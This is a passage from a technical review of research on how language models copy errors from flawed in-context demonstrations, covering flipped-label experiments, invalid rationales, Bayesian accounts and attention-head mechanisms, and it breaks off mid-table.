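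In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the example labels in six two-label tasks, with 16 examples per label, and scored the models against the true labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. If the model had fully followed the flipped labels, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of that. Confusion can't explain a score of 22.5%, because guessing between two labels gives about 50%.

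Smaller models changed much less. The GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it, and small models in other families often stayed above it. This agrees with an earlier test in which Min and colleagues gave two small models demonstrations whose labels were always wrong. In three of the four set-ups, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct demonstrations. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training with a rule from the prompt.

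Training matters as well as size. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained further to follow instructions. When all the labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy dropped as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing. But the instruction training also made models better at learning a new rule that didn't contradict an old one. When "foo" and "bar" replaced "negative" and "positive", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points.

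Small models do not reliably ignore wrong labels either. In an experiment by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-J moved towards the rotated labels, and they traced the effect to components they call false induction heads. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. Studies may disagree partly because they used different numbers of demonstrations, and a longer run of consistent wrong labels is stronger evidence for a new rule. Min and colleagues used 16 by default, Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 for tasks with two labels, and Halawi and colleagues used as many as 40.

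These results show that a model can take a false rule from its prompt, at least when every demonstration supports the rule. They come from models released by 2023 and tasks with answers of a word or two. A model might treat the steps in a worked solution differently.

### Invalid steps with correct answers

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the rationales of eight demonstrations for GSM8K so that the steps no longer made sense but the final answers were still right. In one question, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

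The table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems. The last column is the share of the gain from valid rationales that the invalid ones also produced.

| Model | No rationale | Valid rationale | Invalid rationale | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 76% |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 92% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 101% |

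Wang, Min and colleagues state that invalid rationales achieve over 80 to 90% of the performance of valid ones. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% with invalid rationales and 48.5% with valid ones, a ratio of 81%. But the model scored 15.4% with no rationale at all. Subtracting that baseline from both scores lowers the ratio to 73%, which is a fairer measure of how much of the benefit of valid rationales the invalid ones provide.

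The models did not copy the invalid reasoning in the examples. When their final answers were right, their own steps were nearly always valid too. Text-davinci-002 even solved 62 problems with the invalid rationales that it failed with the valid ones, though the reverse happened on 134 problems. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on worked arithmetic solutions, did no worse with the invalid rationales. The examples apparently led these models to write out steps, and the models could already work out which steps to write.

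But the invalid rationales gave the models little to copy. In another demonstration, 3 cars are in a car park and 2 more arrive, and the rationale multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, then subtracts 1 to reach 5. This has nothing in common with the calculation about chocolates except that both end at the right answer. The eight demonstrations share no method that a model could pick up, much as random labels follow no rule. The nearest equivalent of flipped labels would be a set of demonstrations that repeat the wrong method from the pens example with other goods, each multiplying the number of items by the pack price and giving the resulting wrong answer. The invalid-rationale experiment does not show how models respond to such a set.

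Models did copy another flaw, reasoning that was unrelated to the question. In one version, the researchers kept the arithmetic sound but changed the numbers and the story, so that the question about Leah's chocolates was followed by a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair. Accuracy for text-davinci-002 fell to 11.0%, lower than with no rationales. In 15 of the 20 outputs that the researchers read, the model's reasoning was also unrelated to its question.

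Wang, Min and colleagues conclude that relevance matters much more than validity. Their comparison with the largest gap is confounded, because changing the numbers also changed the answer, from the correct 39 to 21. When they changed only the story and left the numbers and answer correct, accuracy was 32.8%, still below the 39.5% for invalid reasoning. The conclusion therefore holds for this model, but by a smaller margin.

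One objection was that these tasks were few and fairly easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average human rater. They wrote three invalid demonstrations for each task, again with correct answers. In one demonstration, the rationale states that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Averaged over the tasks, the model scored highest with valid rationales, slightly lower with invalid ones, and lowest with demonstrations that gave only the answers. The ranking varied from task to task, and they could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex.

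While preparing the prompts, they found that the published "valid" demonstrations for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. In one, −41 became −61, and the next line gave −61 × −3 as 123. The product is actually 183, but 123 is the right answer to the original problem. The people who wrote those demonstrations confirmed the mistakes. Such errors can easily go unnoticed because the final answer is correct and the model's accuracy doesn't reveal them.

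Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal what it took from the examples either. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models puzzles in which the demonstrations were pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule. The models were worse at working out the rule than at applying it once told it. On one set of language puzzles, they both worked out the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.32% of cases, yet they answered 16.65% correctly when they wrote out their reasoning first. Some right answers therefore followed a wrong statement of the rule. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models also pick up patterns without putting them into words. This is only indirect evidence about worked examples, because the demonstrations had no rationales, but a model might likewise take a wrong rule from a prompt and never state it.

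### When correct demonstrations do harm

Correct demonstrations helped in nearly all of the experiments above, but they hurt the reasoning models in *From Harm to Help*. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, those models lost 6 to 16 percentage points after one good demonstration, or two to five more wrong answers, and up to 35 points after three. For these models, a researcher can't treat performance with correct demonstrations as normal and count any shortfall from it as damage.

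Wang, Liang and colleagues tried to choose demonstrations that would help. For each test question, they searched 114,000 solved problems for the ones closest in meaning. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models had even trained on solutions in the same style, but they lost accuracy too, including the largest, with 32 billion weights. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the losses were smaller, at 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three.

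Demonstrations can interfere at two stages, which the researchers write as

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

The demonstrations, or worked examples, in a prompt affect the model's reasoning, and they are still there when the model turns that reasoning into a final answer. In one test on two models, researchers let the model reason with one demonstration in the prompt, then deleted it before the model answered. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed in the prompt, but lower than when there was no demonstration at all. This suggests that some of the harm came at each stage.

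Wang, Liang and colleagues name two causes. The first is that the model confuses the new problem with the one in the demonstration. Their main example is the question about the digits 1 to 8 and divisibility by 22. The model's solution required the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to each add up to 18, as the two groups roughly did in the demonstration. The researchers describe this as a copied step that ignores what divisibility by 22 requires.

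The example is weaker than it looks. The sums of 18 are correct, so it shows a missing justification more clearly than a false step. If a number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once, its digits add up to 36. For the number to be divisible by 11, the difference between the two sums of alternate digits must be a multiple of 11. That difference must also be even, since the sums total 36, and it can be at most 16. Only 0 fits, so each sum is 18. The model may well have copied the figure without working this out, and according to the researchers it overlooked that the last digit must be even.

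The second cause is that the model fails to transfer the strategy. One physics demonstration calculates how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. It works out the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthens it to allow for time dilation, and multiplies by the speed. The test question needed the same three steps, but the model left out time dilation and got a distance that was too short.

The two causes are sometimes hard to tell apart. In another case, the demonstration lists pairs of neighbours that are not allowed. The test question is about a row of chairs in which two people may sit together but three in a row may not. The model ruled out any two people sitting together. Wang, Liang and colleagues call this a failure to transfer the method of listing forbidden patterns, but the model could equally have copied the restriction on pairs.

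These diagnoses come from individual cases, and the paper does not report how often each occurs. Length may also have contributed to the loss. The demonstrations for AIME contained over 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning on average, and the main comparison was with a prompt that had no demonstration. A comparison with equally long but unrelated text would have shown how much of the loss was due to length. The demonstrations did contain something useful, though, because when the models first extracted the strategy using the researchers' own procedure, Insight-to-Solve, they did better than with no demonstrations.

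Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, ran a more controlled test on ordinary, non-reasoning prompts. They altered the questions in the demonstrations and made sure every answer was still correct. In a film-review task, for example, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, to "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an instruction stating the task, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random draws.

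With the original demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 98.9% of ordinary reviews correctly. When all 32 were altered, its accuracy fell to 66.0%, below the 98.2% it scored with no demonstrations. Llama-2-7B dropped from 100.0% to 56.9%. Newer and larger models lost less accuracy. Among models from 2026, Gemma-4-2B fell from 99.8% to 83.2% and Qwen3.5-9B from 100.0% to 92.0%, while Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.6 points. Qiu and colleagues ran the Qwen3.5 models with their reasoning mode switched off, so these figures do not measure their accuracy with extended reasoning.

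Distraction alone does not explain the effect of the altered demonstrations, because Llama-3.1-8B still scored 95.1% when the researchers filled the same places with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". Qiu and colleagues argue that a prompt full of reversals leads the model to predict a reversal in the next review. A simpler account is that the model gives more weight to "wonderful" than to "can't". The demonstrations would then repeatedly pair praise with "negative", so a correct label on a negated sentence would work like a flipped label.

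The altered demonstrations often helped with altered reviews. On those reviews, Qwen3.5-9B scored 46.1% after the original demonstrations and 93.9% after the altered ones. The original demonstrations could also lower scores sharply, as with Llama-2-7B, which scored 93.6% on altered reviews without any demonstrations and 48.0% with the original ones. Neither account above fits every model, since Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B did even worse on altered reviews after altered demonstrations.

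Qiu and colleagues therefore distinguish a demonstration's correctness from its usefulness, which they define as

usefulness = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

A demonstration's correctness depends only on its own question and answer, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the other demonstrations and the questions that follow.

The same pattern appeared in worked solutions, mostly in weaker models. The researchers added irrelevant numbers to the maths word problems in 16 demonstrations, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. On the harder problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while that of the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did not fall.

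### Two baselines

Qiu and colleagues also tested logic puzzles with eight worked demonstrations. They added distracting facts to the demonstration questions and shuffled the premises, but again left the reasoning and answers unchanged. These are their results on the hardest puzzles.

| Model | No demonstrations | Original demonstrations | Altered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
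| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Qwen2.5-14B was 11.1 points more accurate with the altered demonstrations than with no demonstrations, but 6.9 points less accurate than with the originals. Whether the altered demonstrations seem helpful or harmful therefore depends on the baseline. For Gemma-4-31B, they lowered accuracy in both comparisons, but about half of the 2.7-point loss relative to no demonstrations also occurred with the originals.

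A study of flawed examples faces the same ambiguity and needs three measurements. The first is clean-slate accuracy, the model's accuracy when it sees only the question. The second is its accuracy after a correct example, and the third its accuracy after the flawed one. The total effect of the flawed example then splits into two parts:

flawed − clean-slate = (correct − clean-slate) + (flawed − correct)

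The first term on the right is the effect of having an example, and the second is the effect of the flaw. For text-davinci-002 with the invalid rationales, measured against the prompt that gave bare answers, the total effect of +24.1 points is the sum of +33.1 from the worked examples and −9.0 from the invalid steps. For a reasoning model, the first term may be negative. If such a model scored 50% with no example, 40% after a correct example and 38% after a flawed one, only 2 of the 12 lost points would be due to the flaw.

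The correct and flawed examples should differ only in the error. Matching them in length and subject is not enough, because in the film-review task a change of wording lowered some models' scores by more than 30 points even though every label was right. For the pens problem, both versions should have the same question and layout and about the same number of steps, with 12 × 2 = 24 in one and the correct calculation in the other.

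Which comparison matters more depends on the decision. A prompt writer deciding whether to delete a doubtful example needs to know how well the model does without it, while one deciding whether to spend time correcting it needs to know how much the correction would help. With the reasoning models in *From Harm to Help*, even a corrected example could be worse than none.

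## How a model comes to copy an error

The flipped-label experiments showed that a model can adopt a false rule when every demonstration supports it. Some researchers explain this as statistical inference about which task the prompt contains. Others look inside the network for the components that do the copying.

### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start with the text a model trains on. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model predicts the next word of such a document better if it has inferred what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept.

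Their example of a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Hardly any real document jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is unlikely text under any concept. But it is less unlikely under the biography pattern than under most others, and that pattern makes "Polish" the most probable next word. In general,

p(answer | prompt) = sum over all concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

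The prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how well the concept fits the prompt. A rival concept's weight relative to the right concept's is proportional to exp(n × r), where n is the number of demonstrations and r is the average log of the ratio between the probability the rival gives each demonstration and the probability the right concept gives it. If r is negative, the rival's relative weight shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept eventually determines the prediction, as long as each demonstration supplies more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between demonstrations take away.

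The proof assumes that training text comes from a simple random process and that the prompt's concept was among those in training. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, an ability that depended on the training text having hidden concepts.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept the model learned in training. In this account, the inputs, the outputs, the layout and the pairing of inputs with outputs can all help to locate the concept. This would explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments, since the rest of the prompt still located the task.

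### Three wrong sums

Suppose a prompt contains the sums 4 + 3 = 8, 3 + 2 = 6 and 6 + 0 = 7. The answers could be mistakes in ordinary addition, or they could follow the rule "add, then add one". Bayes' theorem compares the two explanations:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of example 1 × likelihood ratio of example 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds between the two rules before any examples. An example's likelihood ratio is the probability of its answer under one rule divided by the probability of the same answer under the other.

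This example uses invented numbers. Training text contains far more ordinary sums than off-by-one sums, so the prior odds favour ordinary addition by 10,000 to 1. Someone following the off-by-one rule writes 8 for 4 + 3 in 90% of cases, and someone adding normally writes 8 by mistake in 2%. Each off-by-one answer is therefore 45 times more likely under that rule than under ordinary addition.

| Off-by-one examples | Odds | Probability of the odd rule |
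|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 to 1 for ordinary addition | 0.01% |
| 1 | 222 to 1 for ordinary addition | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5 to 1 for ordinary addition | 17% |
| 3 | 9 to 1 for the odd rule | 90% |
| 4 | 410 to 1 for the odd rule | 99.8% |

Each example provides the same evidence, but most of the change in probability occurs with the third. A prompt writer who tested only the first two examples might conclude that the model ignores such errors.

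The result also depends on the prior odds. If the odds against "add, then add one" were only 100 to 1, two examples would put that rule ahead by 20 to 1. Mistakes that people often make, such as adding the denominators of fractions, presumably appear in training text more often than this rule does, so a model might need fewer examples to copy them.

On this account, copying the errors is a reasonable inference. Some prompts contain an unusual rule, as in a puzzle or a cipher, and a model that always corrected the examples would fail on those prompts.

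### Why scattered slips support no single rule

Now suppose the three sums are 4 + 3 = 9, 3 + 2 = 4 and 6 + 1 = 8. The answers are two too high, one too low and one too high. Suppose also that the rules "add two more", "subtract one" and "add one" each start 10,000 to 1 behind ordinary addition, and that any particular wrong answer has a 2% chance under a rule that doesn't predict it. Each of these rules gains a factor of 45 from the one sum it fits. The other two sums are errors under both that rule and ordinary addition, so they favour neither. Each rule still trails ordinary addition by 222 to 1, and all three together trail by 74 to 1. A correct sum in the same prompt would set each of them back by another factor of 45.

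Scattered errors could still do harm, because they are evidence that the writer is careless. This would make every wrong answer slightly more probable without favoring any particular one, so accuracy would fall while the copying rate stayed near its baseline. GPT-J's 15-point loss with random labels may be an example, although the random labels also deprived the model of useful information.

### Where the account is contested

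The likelihood ratios give the same product in any order, so the order of independent examples should not affect a Bayesian reasoner's conclusions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a closely related requirement called the martingale property. For example, a model might be given the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and asked to predict another patient's result. If it first invents results for more patients and adds them to the prompt, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the invented results add no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

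In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (March 2026), Jiao, Wang and Hu measured how one flawed demonstration affects a model's accuracy. They chose two tasks in which models do no better than chance without demonstrations. In one, the model has to infer which arithmetic operation the demonstrations use. In the other, it learns invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". They then corrupted a single demonstration, for example by multiplying where the others added. Across four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct.

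The Bayesian calculation predicts almost no loss from one corrupted example. If the prior odds are even and each example shifts them by a factor of 45, seven correct demonstrations and one corrupted one give odds of 45⁶, or about 8 billion to 1, in favor of the correct operation. Even a factor of 2 would give 64 to 1. But when the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures need a baseline, since a model choosing at random among a few operations would sometimes pick the corrupted one. The same corruption also did more damage in some positions than in others, which the Bayesian calculation can't explain because it ignores order.

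A single error can therefore be harmful. It may matter less in ordinary addition, where training strongly favors the right rule. Jiao and colleagues deliberately removed that influence.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the Bayesian framework but let each further example count for less:

log posterior odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

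Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra examples lose value. The table above assumes an α of 0. With an α of 0.5, also an invented value, the odd rule would become the more probable one at the sixth example instead of the third.

On five sets of yes-or-no questions, the formula's predictions for held-out data closely matched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's actual probabilities, with a correlation of 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern for financial news with permuted labels. They also added a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state, which shifted the whole curve in much the same way as changing the prior odds would.

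The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages of the model's behaviour and picked tasks they expected the model to learn within 128 examples. All the examples in a prompt also supported the same rule, so the fit is not evidence about the seven-against-one case. The formula is a good guide to when a consistent error will take over, but a network could produce the same curve without calculating any odds.

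### Attention heads and induction heads

Language models of this kind consist of layers. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads carry most of the information that moves between tokens. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to every earlier position, then brings over a mixture of the information stored at those positions, weighted accordingly. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total.

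Some attention heads continue repeated sequences, whether or not those sequences are true. If a prompt contains "node struction" and later "node" again, the model tends to predict "struction", even though the pair is meaningless. Catherine Olsson and others described the mechanism in 2022. One head records at each token which token came before it, so "struction" is marked as following "node". When "node" appears again, a second head, called an induction head, finds the token with that mark and makes it more probable as the next token.

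Researchers often use the logit lens to find where in the network an error appears. Normally, the model's output step turns only the last layer's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. This shows where a prediction appears, but not what caused it. To test whether a component such as an attention head helped to cause the prediction, researchers can remove it, for example by setting its output to zero, and see how the answer changes.

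### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues used both methods in 2023, on 11 models with up to 20 billion weights. They compared demonstrations with correct labels to ones with labels rotated by a fixed scheme. In the early layers, predictions were about equally accurate after both. The accuracies diverged sharply at what the researchers call the critical layer. Accuracy then kept rising after correct demonstrations but fell after false ones. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets.

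They then removed everything after a chosen layer, or only the attention heads there. The table shows the average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Model | Correct labels, full model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers removed | False labels, late heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% |

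In GPT-J, removing the late heads helped as much as removing the late layers, while removing the other main component of those layers raised accuracy by only half a point. This suggests that the late heads bring in the false labels. But stopping early recovered only about 10 of the 28 points GPT-J had lost, so the middle layers did not contain a fully formed right answer that the later layers changed to a wrong one. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, the gain was under one point and within the margin of error.

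Halawi and colleagues separated copying from confusion with a permuted score:

permuted score = share of answers that match the rotated label ÷ (1 / number of labels)

The score is the share of texts for which the model gives the rotated label, divided by the share expected from pure guessing, so guessing scores 1. With four labels, a model that gives the rotated label for 45 of 100 texts scores 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8. A model that spreads 60 errors evenly over the three wrong labels gives the rotated label for 20 texts and scores 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. This score doubled in GPT-J, which means that much of the model's lost accuracy came from copying.

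The researchers built a simple dataset of plants, sports and animals to find the heads responsible. When a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then presents "beet", a false induction head gives high weight to the labels after the earlier vegetables, which makes "sport" more probable. The researchers scored each head by the weight it gave to labels of items in the same category as the new word, minus its average weight on the other labels. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J raised the false label far more than the correct one, while random sets of five heads favored neither on average.

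Removing these five heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations across the 14 datasets. It barely changed accuracy after correct demonstrations. The researchers chose the heads using only the invented dataset, so this is good evidence that the same heads copy labels in many tasks. But most of the gap remained, and removing the heads helped less when only half of the labels were false, shrinking the gap by about 15%.

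Jiao and colleagues found a similar division in newer models. When one demonstration was corrupted, the middle layers contained traces of both the right rule and the wrong one, and a preference for one of them emerged only in the late layers. In their logit-lens readings, the probability of the right rule ended at 0.53 when all the demonstrations were correct. With one corrupted demonstration, it ended at 0.39, and the probability of the wrong rule rose from zero to 0.22.

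### Passing on a rule

Copying a label is simpler than copying a method. A false induction head can reproduce "sport" because the word is already in the prompt. But a model that is given 4 + 3 = 8 and 3 + 2 = 6 and then answers 6 + 3 with 10 has repeated the off-by-one error with a number that appears in neither example.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied this kind of off-by-one addition. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the right response never appeared as an answer in the demonstrations. All six models picked up the odd rule, and more examples always helped. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. Gemma-2 9B, tested on single digits, followed the rule in 33% of cases after four examples and 86% after 16. This change was slower than in the invented calculation.

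The researchers then traced the extra "+1" through Gemma-2. In the prompt 1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = ?, the early layers already favour 2 as the next token at the first equals sign. The prompt continues with 3 instead, and one group of heads appears to record the difference at that position. At the last equals sign, a second group of heads attends to the earlier answers and copies the adjustment forward. Ye and colleagues call these function induction heads, because they transfer an operation rather than a particular token. Heads in the last two layers then seem to combine the adjustment with the ordinary sum, which changes the answer from 6 to 7.

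To test this account, the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs the same heads give after normal sums. Off-by-one answers fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum in every case. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

Each head contains only part of the rule. One mainly makes the next number up more likely, another makes the number below less likely, and a third makes all the larger digits more likely. When Ye and colleagues inserted the outputs of nine heads into an unrelated prompt, "2 = 2, 3 = ?", the combined effect favoured 4.

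The same heads shifted letters in a simple cipher and moved the answers to multiple-choice questions along by one letter. They also contributed to addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 is 50 rather than 48. The model mostly failed at this addition when the adjustment depended on a condition. In 100 such sums, it gave the base-10 answer in 68 cases and corrected only one digit in 16.

A consistent arithmetic slip can therefore spread to new numbers, although a slip in only one demonstration seems tied to the numbers in it. If several demonstrations each gave a quotient one too high, such as 12 / 3 = 5, they would contain the type of rule that these heads can pass on. The wrong method in the pens example differs because it replaces one calculation with another instead of adjusting a result, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the heads they found can carry every function.

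It is also unclear how much of in-context learning is this kind of copying. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words that followed the connections in a hidden grid or ring. Arditi had argued that induction heads could explain the model's success at such tasks by recording which word tends to follow which. Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed the two kinds of sequence and found that the model internally represented the grid and the ring separately. They would expect records of word pairs alone to produce a blend.

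They also moved internal numbers from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including pairs of words that had never occurred together in the ring prompt. This second test is weaker than it looks because those pairs had very probably occurred in the grid prompt, and the transplanted numbers could have carried copied pairs with them. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the hidden structure happen together.

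### The pull of any word in the prompt

A token can become more likely in a model's answer just because it appeared in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple factual questions after a short piece of irrelevant text. Every model gave higher probability to tokens that the text had contained. For example, putting the single word "Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" made "Asia" a more likely answer, and putting a random word such as "Promotion" there made that word more likely too. The researchers call this contextual entrainment. Unlike induction, it doesn't require anything in the question to match an earlier part of the prompt.

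The distracting tokens typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which could rise 10- to 100-fold. The right answer often remained the most probable. In questions about capital cities, the distracting city moved from an average rank of 1,757 among the possible next tokens to about 38, but the correct city stayed first. At the average gap between them, the correct city was still about 2,000 times as probable. For questions about the colour of a fruit's flesh, the correct word was only about 2.6 times as probable as the distracting one.

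False statements influenced the model's answers more than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" as an answer to the question about Greece by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". Related text could also help the model answer correctly. With no context, Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia, it favoured "Spanish".

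Entrainment and function induction predict different wrong answers to the notebooks question. The flawed pens demonstration ends in 12 × 2 = 24. Entrainment makes the model more likely to repeat 24 as the price of 20 notebooks, whereas function induction leads it to adopt the flawed method and answer 80. A copying rate captures both effects only if it counts repeated numbers as well as answers produced by the flawed method.

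### What removing the heads would cost

The heads that pass on a false rule also pass on true ones, so removing them to prevent errors can make the model worse at other tasks. When Ye and colleagues disabled the six function induction heads, Gemma-2 also got much worse at the cipher, base-8 addition and the shifted quiz, where the user wanted the model to follow the unusual rule.

Ordinary copying heads are also useful, because some text, such as an account number, has to be repeated exactly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. Removing the meaning-copying heads from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and matching synonyms but did not affect word-for-word copying. Without its token-copying heads, the model could no longer repeat nonsense strings, and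 it paraphrased sentences it had previously copied exactly. Llama-3-8B without its token-copying heads rewrote a Python loop as a different construction.

Other removals do very little damage. Niu and colleagues found 36 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that produced most of the entrainment in questions about capital cities. When these heads were switched off, the distracting city dropped back to an average rank of 1,290, while performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most 3 percentage points. However, the heads differed by type of question and numbered from 30 to 110, so no single set could be removed for every type.

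The amount of harm probably depends on what the model needs from the prompt. Halawi and colleagues tested GPT-J on sentiment and topic labels, which it could partly assign from its training, and losing some access to the demonstrations did little harm there. In the cipher or off-by-one addition, the rule appears only in the demonstrations, so a model that cannot learn it from them cannot do the task.

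The benefit of removing attention heads also varies by model. When Jiao and colleagues removed 5 to 10 heads that were especially sensitive to a corrupted demonstration, accuracy on corrupted prompts showed a relative increase of up to 11% in Llama-3.2-3B but less than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

### From short answers to long reasoning

These head-removal experiments used models with at most 20 billion weights. Removing a head requires access to a model's internals, which companies do not provide for their strongest systems. The experiments that used flawed examples also scored short answers, mostly a label, a word or a number. Jiao and colleagues continued this work in 2026, but they used models of up to 8 billion weights and scored the same kind of short answers.

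In a short-answer test, the model has one chance to copy the error and no chance to correct it. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its attention heads can attend to the flawed demonstration throughout. If a model had a 1% chance of copying the error at each of 100 independent steps, it would copy it at least once in 63% of solutions. After the first copy, induction heads could also pick up the error from the model's own text. However, a model that writes out its steps can also state the odd rule, compare it with ordinary addition and reject it. The short-answer experiments don't show which of these effects is larger.

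In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal numbers whether its chain of thought was correct. Given one correct and one wrong chain, the classifier ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that saw only the text. The models expressed nearly equal confidence in both, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones. The pattern held in Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and in DeepSeek-R1, where the classifier scored 85%.

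The models made those errors themselves rather than copying them from a demonstration. The study is still relevant to copied errors because it shows that a network can contain an error signal without correcting the error. Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to repair the reasoning and could not. They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the computation but does not control it.

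## Which errors do the most damage

The experiments on attention heads mostly scored a single word or number, so they don't show how much a flawed worked solution lowers accuracy. Researchers who measured the effect directly found anything from no loss to the loss of almost every correct answer. The type of error explains part of that range, but how much the model needed the flawed text seems to explain more. Some of the range also comes from a feature of the test materials that researchers overlooked for years.

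### False steps in demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues measured the damage from flawed demonstrations with a 2024 benchmark called NoRa, short for "noisy rationales". Its 26,391 questions cover addition in base 9 and base 11, translating commands into sequences of actions, and family relations such as "aunt's sister's mother". The researchers inserted steps into the demonstrations' reasoning that were either irrelevant, such as a list of the Earth's oceans, or false, but kept every question and answer correct. In base 9, a clean rationale had eight steps, and they added two, four or six more.

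The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, with three demonstrations. "Many" refers to the heaviest of the three doses.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean rationales | Many irrelevant steps | Many false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
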